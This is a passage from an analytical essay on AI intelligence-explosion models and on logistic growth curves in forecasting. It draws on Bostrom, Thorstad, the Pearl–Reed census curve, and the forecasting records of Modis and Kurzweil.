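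The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months. To support the assumption that recalcitrance falls, he supposes that computing capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

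Thorstad points out that chip research effort grew 18-fold, so Bostrom's argument is wrong to treat it as constant. With constant effort, b would be 1, and machine research in proportion to A would raise the exponent to 2. Correcting the error lowers b to 0.8 and the exponent to 1.8, which still produces an explosion. A 33-million-fold improvement in hardware is about 25 doublings, and if each doubling requires 14% more research effort, effort would have to rise only about 30-fold to keep chip progress steady. Thorstad's doubts about bottlenecks are harder to answer, because this calculation assumes that chip research needs only thinking.

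### The replies to Thorstad

The AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla argued that explosive growth is possible even if ideas become much harder to find. He was commenting on a digest of Thorstad's paper, Harris (2024), *Summary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main assumptions are that AI can do most economically useful work and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A simplified version adds one equation to the research equation, in which better technology lets the AI workforce grow faster:

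dL/dt = sAL

Here s is a constant. One solution of the two equations together is

A = (2 − b)/(as(T − t))

so technology becomes infinite at time T. This works for any b below 2, including strongly negative values. The percentage growth rate at a given level of technology is asA/(2 − b). A lower b therefore slows growth but does not prevent the explosion, because the workforce multiplies fast enough to overcome the greater difficulty.

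Korotayev's population model relied on much the same feedback between people and technology, and it failed when families became smaller. AI workers don't have that weakness, since their owners can add more of them whenever it is profitable. But each one still needs chips and electricity that no other worker can use at the same time. Explosive growth therefore depends on the supply of chips and electricity growing as fast as the AI workforce.

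Thorstad answered that he had listed diminishing returns as one of several reasons for scepticism, not as a decisive objection. He also said that Sevilla was describing an economic singularity, whereas his paper was about machine intelligence. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw little distinction, because economists generally regard technology as the main source of long-run growth. Harris agreed with Thorstad. AI could automate most jobs and speed up the economy without becoming intelligent enough to overpower humanity. That is a good reason not to treat the economic models as evidence for Bostrom's forecast, but the models still show that diminishing returns and accelerating technology are compatible.

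Sevilla also said that growth had been accelerating for most of human history, which Thorstad called deeply misleading. In Thorstad's view, the economy moved from slower to faster types of growth, but growth did not accelerate within any of them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a series of such moves sounds very much like acceleration. In both accounts, growth rates rose over the long run, which is enough to challenge the idea that growth always slows. Whether to expect another rise depends on which account is right, because a steady feedback would keep working by itself, while a new type of growth may need a new cause.

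Other commenters thought Thorstad had exaggerated the danger of bottlenecks. If AI developers run short of training data, for example, they can design methods that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This is again the argument from deliberate search. It is strongest where one input can replace another, and applies less to experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. This seems a reasonable reading of the models, which allow a burst of rapid growth but don't require it to continue through many orders of magnitude. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research can test directly for such a burst.

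### Physical limits

Nothing can grow to infinity in a finite world, so any growth equation that reaches infinity on a particular date must fail before then. Physical limits already constrain some technologies. Thorstad notes that transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes circuits harder to power without overheating. A different kind of computer might avoid those problems, but it would still need energy and matter.

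Naudé gives a broader limit. Even perfectly clean energy ends up as heat. If global energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, as it has over the past century, it would rise roughly 9,000-fold in about 400 years, and the waste heat would be enough to boil the Earth's surface. The same rise would take about 900 years at 1% a year and only 95 years at 10%, so when the limit arrives depends on the growth rate, which is what people are arguing about.

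He is less careful with GDP. He writes that growth of about 2% a year would take world output to $500 trillion by 2037 and to more than $30 quadrillion by 2046. Output growing at 2% a year would rise by about a fifth in those nine years, but his figures rise more than sixtyfold, so they must come from much faster growth. His conclusion that output cannot grow forever doesn't depend on these figures, but they make the limit look far closer than 2% growth would.

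The waste-heat limit also applies to energy use on Earth, not to how much people achieve with each unit of energy. Garrett (2013), in *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth*, tries to link the two by assuming a fixed relationship between the world's accumulated wealth and its energy consumption. Under that assumption, a limit on energy is also a limit on wealth, but the assumption fails if people learn to create more wealth with the same energy.

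Garrett treats civilisation as a physical system that consumes energy to draw in raw materials, much as a cloud droplet grows by drawing in water vapour. He argues that, for a given energy reserve, the inflow of material rises with the cube root of the system's size. The system's surface area increases with the square of its length, but the gradient that drives material across the surface gets shallower as the length increases. Multiplying the two effects leaves only the length, which is the cube root of the volume. If nothing decayed, this would be the same as the research equation with fixed effort and b equal to one-third, so growth would slow without reaching a ceiling.

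In his full model, past growth lowers the rate of return on wealth according to a logistic equation, but discoveries of new energy reserves raise it again. The model is one of the few attempts to derive a slowdown from physics rather than from an analogy with living things. But predicting when the slowdown will happen would require forecasting those discoveries.

For computing, the date is just as sensitive to the pace. The roughly 40 doublings that Kurzweil thought remained in 2012 would take about 40 years at one a year. But the figures for Moore's law suggest that, with a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take 14% longer than the one before. Starting from one year, 40 doublings would then take more than a thousand years.

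## The case that there is no growth law to extend

Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but they don't determine its path until then. The British statistician Udny Yule made the same criticism of Malthus in a 1925 address, which Shulman (1997) quotes at length in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*. Yule pointed out that Malthus had shown that a population in a confined area cannot keep doubling, which does not establish how it does grow.

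Modis treats the logistic equation as a natural law. Some mathematicians and ecologists argue that it isn't a law even for animals, only a convenient curve that fits many kinds of data. If they are right, the first premise of the argument for extending it to technology is false.

### One S-shape among many

Verhulst chose his equation for its simplicity. He thought percentage growth must fall once good land became scarce, and he acknowledged that there were infinitely many possible hypotheses about how it falls. He picked a fall proportional to the increase in population, which gives the factor (1 − X/M) in the logistic equation.

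When Pearl and Reed rediscovered the logistic equation in 1920, they warned that fitting a curve to data cannot by itself reveal the law behind it. So they first assumed that crowding slows growth, then checked that the resulting curve matched the American census.

A good fit is weak evidence if many other curves would fit too. The mathematician William Feller tested whether they would in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940). *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011) recounts that Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment, chose several S-shaped formulas at random and ranked them by the usual measures of fit, and that the logistic came last. One experiment can't show that the logistic always fits worse, but Feller only needed to show that a good fit doesn't single it out. He concluded that the published fits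 added no significant support for the logistic beyond the plausibility of the reasoning behind the equation.

Statisticians have formulas for a great many S-shaped curves. One such curve shows the share of adults shorter than a given height, which rises from 0 to 100% as the height increases. Michael Savageau, who worked on general equations for growth, remarks that an enormous number of these formulas could serve as growth curves.

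Feller adds, in a passage quoted in the collection *William Feller* (2020), that researchers had found both the height and the weight of plants and animals to be logistic, although they cannot both be. Suppose an animal keeps its proportions as it grows, so that its weight rises with the cube of its height. If its height follows a logistic curve, it gains weight fastest at 42% of its final weight, not at the 50% that a logistic curve for weight would require. Researchers who found a good fit for both were using a test too weak to detect the difference.

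A forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. If the growth rate has just peaked at a size of 100, the ceiling is 200 on a logistic curve but 272 on a Gompertz curve, a common alternative whose inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz to fit more widely than any other S-curve with three adjustable constants, so switching to it doesn't settle which curve a forecaster should use.

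### Where the logistic works

Yeast in a closed flask of sugar solution does follow a logistic curve quite well, and the reason is easy to see. Let F be the sugar left in the flask, and suppose the cells multiply at a rate proportional to it:

dX/dt = kFX

Each new cell uses up a fixed amount of sugar, u. If the flask starts with an amount S and very few cells, then F = S − uX, and

dX/dt = kX(S − uX) = kSX(1 − X/(S/u))

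This is the logistic equation with r = kS and a ceiling of S/u, the number of cells the sugar can make. An experimenter can work out this ceiling before growth slows and double it by doubling the sugar.

Even here the equation is only approximate. Yeast cells with plenty of sugar can't eat faster when given more, so real growth stays close to exponential for longer than the equation predicts and then stops more abruptly.

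Larger animals depart further from the logistic equation than yeast does. *WLF 448*, a University of Idaho course on wildlife ecology, lists among the equation's assumptions a straight-line relationship between crowding and growth and an immediate response to crowding. Yeast divides within hours, so a shortage affects its growth almost at once. Deer take much longer to mature, and a herd can outgrow its food before births fall.

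Winley raises a subtler problem, which comes from the randomness of births and deaths. Take two dishes that can each hold 200 cells, one with 50 cells and the other with 150. If r is 10% an hour, each dish gains 3.75 cells in the next hour. But the logistic equation gives a gain of 5 for a dish with 100 cells, the average of the two. Winley proves that if births and deaths depend on the actual population, the average population cannot follow the logistic equation exactly. This is a reason not to call the equation an exact law. But in a flask with billions of yeast cells, chance differences are so small that the error hardly matters, and the equation can still be used.

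*Logistic Law of Population Growth* (Royama, 2021) calls the classical curve of Verhulst, Pearl and Reed "an empirical law without theoretical bases" and describes the usual reading of its ceiling as the environment's carrying capacity as misleading. Royama then builds a model from ecological first principles, so he doesn't deny that population growth has causes ecologists can study. The yeast calculation similarly derives an S-curve from facts about sugar and cells, and different facts would give a different curve. Extending the result to computing would require similar facts about computing, which a chart with a similar shape does not supply.

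The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pearl-Verhulst logistic process* notes that populations often follow the logistic curve closely even when its assumptions fail, and that people have wrongly come to regard the curve as a universal law as a result. It gives the example of the United States population from 1790 to 1920.

### The American population forecast

Pearl and Reed made their calculation in 1919, using the 13 censuses from 1790 to 1910. In the form they soon settled on, their curve was

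y = 197.27/(1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313x))

where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is therefore 197.27 million. The inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last census they used.

Pearl, Reed and Kish compared the forecast with three new censuses in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940). It was 1.6% too high for 1920, a quarter of a per cent too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if its conditions of growth did not change drastically, and had promised a new curve if there was such a change. They weren't sure that the 1940 count was evidence of one, but they calculated a new curve, partly "as a token of good faith". The new curve's ceiling was 184 million people.

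The new curve fitted the 16 censuses better, with a typical error of 0.88 million people, compared with 1.37 million for the old one. Pearl and his colleagues declined to predict which curve would do better in 1950, but hoped to report the result then.

The table continues the comparison with the census counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. All figures are in millions. (The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which add fewer than two million people.)

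| Year | Census | First curve (ceiling 197) | Revised curve (ceiling 184) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | 166.3 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |

The first curve forecast the population very accurately for two decades. The revision made the forecast worse, because the additional data included the slow growth of the 1930s. By 1970 the population had passed the ceilings of both curves, and by 2000 it was 43% above the higher one.

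Texas A&M University also fitted a logistic curve to the whole period from 1790 to 2000, and got a ceiling of 442.5 million. That curve starts at 7.8 million people in 1790, twice the 3.9 million the census counted. So a single logistic can fit the later growth only by getting the start badly wrong.

### Did technology move the ceiling?

A supporter of the model by Korotayev and colleagues, in which inventions keep raising the limit on population, might say this happened in the United States. American farmers did learn to grow far more food per acre, and medicine lowered the death rate.

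But the timing doesn't fit well. American farmers were struggling with surpluses in the 1930s, so a shortage of food was not what slowed growth. Families had fewer children during the Depression and more after the Second World War, and the birth rate rose from 17.9 per thousand people in 1940 to 23.6 in 1950. Immigration also supplied about a third of the country's growth in the two decades before the First World War, according to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*. Congress then restricted it in the 1920s and relaxed the rules in 1965. Better technology helped to feed and house the additional people, but decisions about family size and immigration explain the changes in the growth rate better.

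It is also hard to show that the ceiling moved at all. An experimenter who adds sugar to a flask of yeast can tell that the ceiling has risen without counting the yeast, because the ceiling depends on the sugar. Nobody had a comparable independent measure for the United States. The figure of 197 million was just the level at which a fitted curve flattened, so saying that the ceiling rose only restates that the forecast was wrong.

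Pearl and Reed's condition doesn't help much either. They allowed for so many kinds of change (climatic, geological, biological, economic and social) that one can always find a change to explain a failed prediction.

Yule's version was stricter. He observed that percentage growth on a logistic curve falls continuously from the start, so a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising cannot be on a simple logistic curve. It might be moving to a new one, for instance because a farming country is industrializing. The American population grew by about 7% in the 1930s, 15% in the 1940s and more than 18% in the 1950s. By Yule's test it had left its curve, but a forecaster in 1940 could not have known that this would happen.

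In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) would exclude the case on other grounds. He requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply, competes for a limited resource and doesn't mutate too much. He considers the United States a worse candidate than the Soviet Union because people from different cultures have never stopped arriving. The restriction is reasonable, but it weakens his own argument, because he fits logistic curves to the American economy, which those arrivals helped to build. Under his restriction, computing is an even poorer candidate and would also fall outside the law, because its designers keep changing it.

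### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Pearl and Reed were in a fairly good position to forecast, since the population had already reached 47% of their fitted ceiling by 1910. Forecasters of a young technology usually have much less evidence.

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − X/M). At 1% of the ceiling it is 99% of r, the rate at which growth began, and at 0.1% of the ceiling it is 99.9% of r. So two processes of the same size, one with a ceiling ten times higher than the other, can have growth rates that differ by less than one percentage point. The table follows two such processes as they double:

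| Size | Growth rate as a share of r, ceiling 1,000 | Growth rate as a share of r, ceiling 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 80 | 92% | 99.2% |
| 160 | 84% | 98.4% |
| 320 | 68% | 96.8% |

A forecaster who can measure growth rates only to within a tenth of r can't tell the two apart until the size passes about 110. By then each has grown elevenfold, and the one with less room has used up a ninth of it. Real measurements may be less precise. If a quantity doubles in a year but each reading can be off by 10%, the measured growth could be between 1.6-fold and 2.4-fold.

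Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, calls it naive to extend early growth as an exponential forever, and only slightly less naive to assume that growth is logistic and calculate the ceiling from the same early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues more generally that S-curves often fit the past impressively but tend to forecast poorly unless the data span the inflection point, by which time much of the growth people wanted to forecast is over.

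Modis has studied these errors more thoroughly than most of his critics. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, carried out some 35,000 fits on simulated data. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. (In 2007 Modis gave the confidence as 95%.)

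To use this rule, a forecaster has to know that the data cover half of the curve, which depends on the ceiling. In practice, forecasters measure progress along the fitted curve, so a ceiling estimate that is far too low also makes the data look more complete than they are. The simulated data came from S-curves, so the rule allows for noisy measurements but not for growth that isn't logistic.

The American forecast shows how much that omission can matter. In 1940 the population was 71% of the revised ceiling, and census counts have errors well below 10%. By the rule of thumb, the true ceiling should have been at most about 221 million, but the population passed that figure in the 1970s.

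Modis also warns that fitting programs are biased towards early, low ceilings, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and chooses the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He blames bad luck and points out that the miss was within the expected error. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but with a margin this wide, ten years of data can seldom show that the law is wrong.

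The forecaster also has to decide what to plot. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its total revenue since its founding, and got dramatically different forecasts. Microsoft keeps earning a steady amount if its quarterly revenue levels off, but eventually earns nothing if its total revenue does. Modis says the choice depends on whether the company is a passing phenomenon or here to stay, but that is a large part of what forecasters need a long-range forecast to find out.

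Anyone fitting an S-curve to AI progress faces the same difficulties. Ge and colleagues, for example, put the inflection point only months before their last data point.

### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), explained why a long record may be a poor guide to the future. He distinguished laws, which hold whenever and wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which belong to a particular place and period and last only as long as the circumstances that sustain them. One of his examples was population growth, which might continue in the same way for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

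Popper also argued that the history of life, or of human society, is a single process, and that nobody can establish a universal law by watching one case. Someone who had only ever seen one caterpillar could measure it every day without learning that it would become a butterfly.

This counts heavily against Kurzweil's broad law. Fisher and Severini say he started from computer hardware and extended the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He has only one universe to observe. They also describe a precursor, the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later applied it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

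Modis is in a better position because he can point to many growth processes that have finished, but he still has to show that technology belongs with them. His envelope curve for all of history is also a single, unfinished case.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2008) makes the more practical objection that people who predict a singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely and then apply it to biology and the mind as well. The engineers who worked to keep Moore's law going never denied that it would eventually run into physical limits. He complains that believers in the singularity take the next breakthrough for granted while the industry worries about whether it will come.

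Nordmann's best example is the brain-computer interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute with their thoughts, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that the interface would be as fast as speech by 2020. But two data points fit almost any curve. A straight line through them reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while an exponential passes a million bits. Nordmann argues that both the data and the enthusiasts leave out what limits the speed, the intense concentration each bit requires. Engineers might find a way around that limit, but forecasting whether they will requires studying brains and electrodes.

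Nordmann is less persuasive when he denies that technology has accelerated. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. One reader answered with a list of dozens of changes since 1957. Neither had a way to measure how much a change matters, which was also the problem with the milestones data.

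Nordmann was writing about exponentials, but his criticism applies equally to a fitted S-curve, because the flat part of the curve also lies beyond the data. A forecaster who draws that part without identifying what will slow the technology is extrapolating just as Kurzweil does.

### Forecasting without a law

Defenders of growth curves can reply that a forecast doesn't need a law. Marchetti thought a rule should be accepted if it passes tests, whether or not anyone can explain it. Pearl and Reed's curve passed two tests, in 1920 and 1930, and anyone who used it to plan schools or railways in those years would have done well. But the curve then failed, and Pearl and Reed had no warning because they did not know which circumstances it depended on.

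Popper himself accepted that forecasters can predict from a trend once they have explained it, as long as the conditions in the explanation persist. Peterka, for example, traced the steady pattern in the Fisher-Pry model to a steady cost advantage. A forecaster can check the costs every year and, if the gap closes, revise the forecast before the market shares depart from the curve.

Modis also says that his forecasts hold only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before. They said many times, so he told them that the forecast already allowed for it. This is sensible advice for a company whose rivals launch products every year, but it is harder to apply to rare events. For example, Americans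 had been through wars and depressions before 1940, and it isn't obvious whether the baby boom that followed was a new kind of event.

A useful condition is specific enough to check before the forecast comes due. For the American population, the obvious conditions were the birth rate, the death rate and immigration, and demographers now project each separately. For computer chips, one can check whether manufacturers are still increasing their research spending, whether the next generation of equipment works in the laboratory, and whether customers will pay for it. The answers may support a confident forecast for several years, but rarely for the several decades over which Modis and Kurzweil disagree.

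This reply defends many forecasts, but not the extension argument. A growth law was attractive because people could use the growth of rabbits and yeast to predict the future of technology. But if a forecast is only as good as our knowledge of the conditions behind it, a forecast about chips has to be based on what we know about chips.

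## What the record of forecasts shows

Even without a proven law behind it, a growth curve would deserve some trust if the people who use it forecast better than others. Modis and Kurzweil have both given dates for their forecasts, and many of those dates have passed.

### Modis's ceilings

In his 2012 chapter, Modis argued that several supposedly explosive trends were already slowing down:

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | What happened |
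|---|---|---|
| Americans who use the internet | Already at a ceiling of 72% | More than 90% by 2024 |
| EU residents who use it | Little more than 67% | More than 90% by 2024 |
| People elsewhere who use it | From 18% to 33% in ten years, then a pause | Nearly two-thirds by 2024 |
| US economic growth | Slows steadily from 2013 | About 2% in 2013, nearly 3% in 2024 |
| Transistors on a processor | Less than eight times the 2012 level, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | About 30 times the 2012 level by 2023 |

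His forecast for internet use had a sensible shape but the wrong ceilings. He thought Europeans might always use the internet a little less than Americans because they accept less change, and pointed out that they own fewer cars and never went to the moon. The gap has since closed. He expected Africa, China and India to come online only after about a decade of slow growth while they built the infrastructure. That slow decade didn't happen, partly because people in poorer countries went online with mobile phones instead of waiting for desktop computers.

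Forecasters who fit an S-curve to early data are likely to overestimate how fast a product will spread and underestimate how many people will adopt it. Van Den Bulte and Lilien examined such models in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*. They report that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data, and that the estimated influence of existing users on new ones tends to fall as researchers add later data.

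Modis's forecast for the American economy had stronger statistical support. He placed the midpoint of the curve around 2013, after which the economy should have added less output each year. But it grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024, when it was more than a quarter larger than in 2013, so it added much more output in each of those years than it had in 2013.

A simple exponential forecast would also have been wrong. A logistic curve growing by 2% a year at its midpoint in 2013 puts output 22% higher by 2024. An exponential growing by 3.2% a year, the American average from 1929 to 2013, puts it 41% higher. Output actually rose by about 31%, roughly halfway between the two. Modis was right that growth had slowed since the mid-twentieth century, but it did not keep slowing as his curve implied.

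Modis chose the date of the transistor ceiling instead of estimating it from the data. He made the fitted curve level off by the late 2020s and relied on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more doublings. In 2012 Intel launched a processor with 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because Apple's chip includes graphics circuits, but a 30-fold rise in 11 years means a doubling every two and a quarter years, not much slower than the two years of Moore's law. Modis, Moore and Kurzweil all expected Moore's law to end too soon. Moore had put the end at around 2015, and according to Modis, Kurzweil expected this paradigm to run out before 2020.

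Modis's estimate for Microsoft Windows relied on Windows XP having had the longest life of any version. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. By his reasoning, the midpoint of the Windows curve would have to be more than a decade later, and the predicted end of Windows would move from the late 2020s to around the middle of the century.

Modis gave American oil production as an example of a trend that had visibly turned into an S-curve. On his figures, the total produced since the nineteenth century had reached 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s and 20% in 1951. A logistic curve through those two points reaches about 92% by 2012, with annual production shrinking by about 5% a year. Instead, annual production doubled between 2012 and 2024, because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale. Modis could call this the start of a new S-curve, but it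 could not have been predicted from the old one.

His AIDS forecast, which held until new drugs changed the conditions, is still his best.

### Coal, gas and nuclear power

A logistic curve should fit market shares better than transistor counts, because the maximum market share is known. Modis reproduced a chart of world energy, made with Marchetti's method, that showed coal in steady decline and projected that natural gas would replace oil. When Modis updated the chart about twenty years after drawing it, coal had kept some of the share projected for gas.

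In 2024 coal still supplied more than a quarter of the world's energy, compared with about a third from oil and about a quarter from gas, and the world burned more coal than ever before. The forecast of coal's decline was more accurate in some countries. Modis complained that Britain and the United States were reluctant to give up coal, but Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 and American power companies have replaced much of their coal with gas. Growth in China's coal use outweighed both declines. Peterka's attention to costs would have been more useful here than the curve, because coal was cheaper than gas in China.

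Modis said that the gap between coal's actual share and its projected decline put pressure on the system, and that environmentalists would probably express this pressure. But if every departure from a curve counts as pressure to return to it, no data can be evidence against the curve.

He drew a line for nuclear power by analogy with earlier energy sources, and nuclear's share was approaching it when he updated the chart. The share then fell from about 6% of world energy around 2000 to about 4% in the early 2020s, while the line kept rising.

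The chart also included a future source called "Solfus", which Modis thought might involve solar energy and nuclear fusion. Solar power has become a large industry, but no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

### Kurzweil's dates

In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil presented a chart of computing speed per constant dollar that ran to 2008, and said the trend was speeding up. Graphics cards allow a rough check of the trend since then. Nvidia's GTX 280 cost $649 in 2008 and could perform 933 billion calculations a second. Its RTX 5090 cost $1,999 in 2025 and could perform about 105 trillion. After inflation, a dollar bought about 53 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2008, which means a doubling roughly every three years.

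The newer card can also do less precise arithmetic that is useful for AI, and Nvidia advertises a peak speed for it that is about 32 times higher. Counting all of that speed shortens the doubling time to about a year and a half. Two products are a small sample, but by either measure the doubling time is longer than the one year Kurzweil reported. Price-performance kept growing enormously, as he expected, but its growth did not speed up.

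He had also named three-dimensional chips as the next paradigm. Manufacturers now build memory chips with hundreds of layers of cells, but most processors still have nearly all their transistors in a single layer.

Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would do are harder to score, because anyone can pick flattering or embarrassing ones. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the best human chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 1999 he expected people to produce most of their text by dictation in 2009, but they didn't. Scoring a whole set of predictions is fairer. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to assess about a hundred predictions for 2019 from Kurzweil's 1999 book, they judged more than half false. His predictions for 2009 had been more accurate.

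One of his longest-range forecasts looks much stronger. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The bet requires much longer interviews, so this result doesn't settle the bet, but many experts once thought 2029 was far too early.

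The success gives only limited support to Kurzweil's growth law. Hardware improved more slowly than he expected, and AI companies made up part of the difference by spending far more on it. He had argued that success attracts investment, so he can claim some credit for anticipating this spending, but it cannot grow much faster than the economy for long.

### When growth levels off later than expected

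Some forecasters have repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects several cases, including the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power. Successive editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual installations would stop growing or even dip, but they kept rising, from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 600 in 2024, an average of 29% a year. *Beyond 2050* (2025) also finds that the agency consistently underestimated solar growth.

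In its scenarios, the agency works out the consequences of particular government policies and doesn't assume an S-curve. Even if installations had stayed level, the total would have kept growing. But a reader who used the scenarios as forecasts would have been badly wrong for more than a decade.

People who simply extended the trend could be wrong in the other direction. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared an optimistic scenario from the agency, in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050, with a rough extrapolation in which solar supplies 20% of all energy by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and no more than about 3% of its energy. Solar's share of electricity had been doubling about every three years, and at that pace it would pass 16% before 2030. But for the extrapolation to be right, solar's share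 of all energy would have to rise about sevenfold in three years.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) assumes that solar deployment will keep growing by 30% a year. At that pace, solar panels would generate as much electricity in about ten years as all the world's power stations did in 2024. Growth could continue beyond that if people use electricity to replace other fuels, but the size of the market could soon limit growth. *Beyond 2050* allows for such a limit by fitting a logistic curve to solar and wind capacity, which assumes that both will eventually level off.

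The United Nations made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart on which UN demographers repeatedly projected that the decline was about to ease, while birth rates kept falling at the same pace. In South Korea, the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly. The demographers were right that the decline had to ease eventually, because a birth rate cannot fall below zero, but they could not predict when from that limit alone.

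### When growth does level off

Other trends have stopped. The official airspeed record rose for about seventy years as jets replaced propellers and engineers improved both. An American SR-71 reached about 3,530 kilometres an hour in 1976, and nobody has broken the record since. Astral Codex Ten attributes this partly to engine limits and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop faster aircraft.

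Faster flight was physically possible. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15, which another aircraft had to carry into the air, flew about twice as fast as the SR-71. Speeds stopped climbing partly because few customers needed to fly that fast, and even the supersonic airliner Concorde, which was much slower than the SR-71, left service in 2003 without a successor. This supports Modis's argument that growth can end because people stop wanting more. It also fits Kurzweil's picture of successive paradigms, except that no new paradigm followed.

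Astral Codex Ten proposes a rule for trends that nobody understands, which is to expect them to last about as long again as they already have. In one version of the rule, a trend that has lasted a years has this chance of lasting at least x more:

a/(a + x)

In 1976 the airspeed record had been rising for about seventy years, so the rule gave it an even chance of still rising in 2046. But the record had already stopped rising. One miss doesn't refute a rule about chances, and an engineer with no other information could hardly have done better. Aircraft makers, however, knew what faster engines would cost and how few people would pay for them.

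Car ownership in the United States has also levelled off. The share of households with a vehicle rose from about 78% in 1960 to about 90% in 2000. It has since gained only a percentage point or two, because most households without a car cannot afford one, cannot drive, or live where they don't need one.

Anyone can support either side by choosing among these cases, citing solar power against those who expect S-curves or airspeed against those who extend trends. Astral Codex Ten calls its collection a "Hall of Fame" of misidentified S-curves, so it leaves out forecasters who correctly predicted a plateau.

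A good fit to a finished series can mislead in the same way. *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020) reviews a book in which the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil re-examines an S-curve that other writers had fitted to Mozart's compositions. They had concluded that his creativity was 91% exhausted when he died at 35, and that 18 works from his infancy were missing. Smil fitted four different growth curves to the same record, and all four matched it well, but their projected totals by age 50 ranged from fewer than 800 works to more than 1,300.

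### Tests on many technologies

Researchers can avoid picking cases by applying the same method to every technology they have data on. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered cost and production data for 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past year, they fitted six forecasting rules to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed.

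The generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, did nearly as well as the best rule, Wright's law. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed that rule in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under it, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two rules gave similar results because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose total production grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 10% a year. Production then doubles every 2.6 years, during which cost falls by 24%, so both rules give the same forecast.

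Nagy and colleagues also found that information technologies improve along the same kind of curve as other technologies. Computer hardware got cheaper much faster than beer did, but both fell in price roughly exponentially. This weakens Kurzweil's case for treating information technologies as a separate class with their own law, and it counts against the view that exponential progress is an anomaly peculiar to computers. However, none of the six rules tested was an S-curve, so the test can't show whether a logistic curve would have done better.

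Farmer and Lafond used a similar database to measure how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + trend + random shock

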